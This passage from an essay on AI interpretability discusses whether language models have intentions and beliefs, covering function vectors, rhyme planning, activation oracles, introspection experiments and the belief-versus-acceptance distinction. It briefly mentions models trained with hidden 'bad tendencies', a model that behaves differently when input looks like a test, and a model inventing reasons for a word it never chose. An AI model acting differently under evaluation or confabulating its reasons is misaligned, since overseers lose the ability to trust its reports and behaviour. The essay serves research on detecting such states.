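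Intentions have received more attention. The philosopher Iwan Williams, whose study Friedman and Duede describe, took his account of intention from Michael Bratman. On this account, an intention's function is to make the world fit its content. It can be about something distant in time, and it can be abstract, as when someone intends to buy a present but has not decided what to buy. It also involves commitment, so a person who has decided tends to stop deliberating, and her intentions fit together into a plan.

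Williams considered two kinds of inner state. One is the function vector, which Eric Todd and colleagues described in 2024. If a prompt lists pairs such as "hot, cold" and "big, small", a model will continue "fast" with "slow". Todd and colleagues identified the parts of the network that mattered most for such a task and averaged their outputs. Adding the resulting vector to the activations for a different prompt made the model perform the task without any examples.

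Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found the other kind of state when they studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Before starting the second line, the model had active states for words that could end it, such as "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" but no longer rhymed.

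According to Friedman and Duede, Williams concluded that both kinds of state can be abstract and plausibly have the function of bringing something about. Some of these states concern words at least ten places ahead. But the evidence for commitment was weaker, because words the model had not chosen continued to influence the line. For example, a model that was going to end a line on "hat" might write one that would also suit "cat". Williams thought that if these states are intentions, they differ from ours.

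Friedman and Duede question this last step. People often keep a second option open after they have decided. Someone who intends to take the train may pack so that she could still catch the bus, and we would still say she intends to take the train. To distinguish a planner with a fallback from a system that never settled on an option, researchers would have to see what the system does when the first option becomes impossible or the alternative becomes slightly more attractive. Suppressing "rabbit" is a first step towards such a test, but the plan covers only one line of verse.

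### Reading activations as sentences

A probe tests for one thing, which researchers must choose in advance. Newer methods aim to describe activations in ordinary language. In December 2025, Adam Karvonen and colleagues described "activation oracles", language models trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. They tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to hold particular information or bad tendencies, so the correct answers were known. The oracles could recover such information even when it appeared nowhere in the text given to the model, although they had not been trained on activations from any model altered in this way.

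The method is promising because researchers can ask an oracle about anything. But an oracle is also a language model, and it can produce a fluent answer whether or not the activations support it. Tests with planted secrets show that oracles can be right, but when nobody knows the answer in advance, researchers need another way to check it. In March 2026, Senthooran Rajamanoharan, Neel Nanda and a colleague reported that current versions are hard to use. An answer such as "the user is a woman" also doesn't show whether the model being studied believes this or is only considering it.

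Researchers can also plant a state in a model and check whether the model reports it correctly. In 2025, Lindsey recorded the pattern of activations associated with a concept, added it to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it noticed an unusual thought. In the best conditions, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, and it hardly ever reported an unusual thought when he had added nothing. In the successful cases, it reported the thought before the concept had affected anything it wrote, so it could not have inferred the answer from its own words.

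In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually called the word an accident. When he also planted the word's concept in the earlier activations, the model was more likely to accept the word as its own and give a reason for it. The model's answer therefore depended partly on its inner states, but the reason it gave was invented, since it had never chosen the word.

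Models differ in this ability. Cooney and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B, which many earlier lie-detection studies used, was unreliable at judging its own states. A success rate of 20% in favourable conditions shows that some self-reports are caused by the states they describe, but it is too low to justify relying on any particular report.

### Belief or acceptance?

Friedman and Duede have a more general objection to looking for beliefs inside a model. Bratman distinguished believing something from accepting it, or taking it for granted when deciding what to do. A defence lawyer may accept in court that her client is innocent, and base every argument on it, without believing it. She would not trust him alone with her valuables at home. Acceptance can change with the stakes, whereas belief should change with the evidence and stay the same across settings.

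During the trial, the lawyer's acceptance would meet Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions about as well as a belief would, because it may be accurate, fits with the other things she says, and guides what she does. Friedman and Duede argue that a probe trained on labelled sentences cannot tell acceptance from belief in a language model either. To tell them apart, researchers have to observe the model in varied settings, changing the evidence in some and the practical stakes in others.

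They support this with a lesson from neuroscience that John Krakauer and colleagues drew in 2017. Some fish produce weak electric fields and locate objects in the dark by sensing how the objects distort those fields. When two of these fish meet, each alters its field to avoid interfering with the other's. Researchers mapped this response in detail by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. Scientists realised only when they watched fish catching prey that signals across the whole body come mainly from other fish, while prey affect a small area. They then applied small, local signals and discovered a mechanism for filtering them that the earlier experiments had missed.

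The scientists had access to the fish's nerves, but they used the wrong signals because they did not yet know what the fish used its electric sense to do. Researchers could make a similar mistake with language models. Poulis and colleagues got different truth directions when they added a question to the prompt, and they might differ again when a model is halfway through repairing a program instead of reading isolated sentences about cities.

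Friedman and Duede go further and suggest that scientists can answer many urgent questions about models from behaviour alone. They cite a 2025 study by Jiayi Geng and colleagues, who found that models changed their stated opinions and their choices after long discussions or reading. Anyone deciding whether to trust a model can use that result without settling whether the model has beliefs. But behavioural evidence would not help much with a model that behaves differently when its input looks like a test, since researchers might never see how it behaves otherwise.

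Defenders of inner evidence have good replies. Herrmann and Levinstein require that a belief guide behaviour, so they do not propose reading beliefs from activations alone. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that researchers have less behavioural evidence about models than about people, but have perfect access to the models' internals. The gap in behavioural evidence has narrowed now that models work for hours with files and tools. Access to internals still matters, because different attitudes can produce the same behaviour even across varied settings.

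Suppose a coding agent receives a message that a backup has finished. It relies on the message when renaming a file, but checks the backup again before deleting the only other copy. It may have accepted that the backup had finished only until a mistake would have been serious. Or it may have believed this throughout and checked anyway to be careful. Its actions are the same in both cases. With a reliable probe for whether the agent takes the backup to be complete, researchers could test whether the reading drops when only the stakes change. They could also show the agent an error message, which should lower the reading if the state is a belief.

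Such an experiment would need a probe that measures the same thing in both situations. Adding a single question can rotate the truth direction by almost 90 degrees, so the researchers would first have to test the probe in each situation on facts they know the agent has the evidence to get right.
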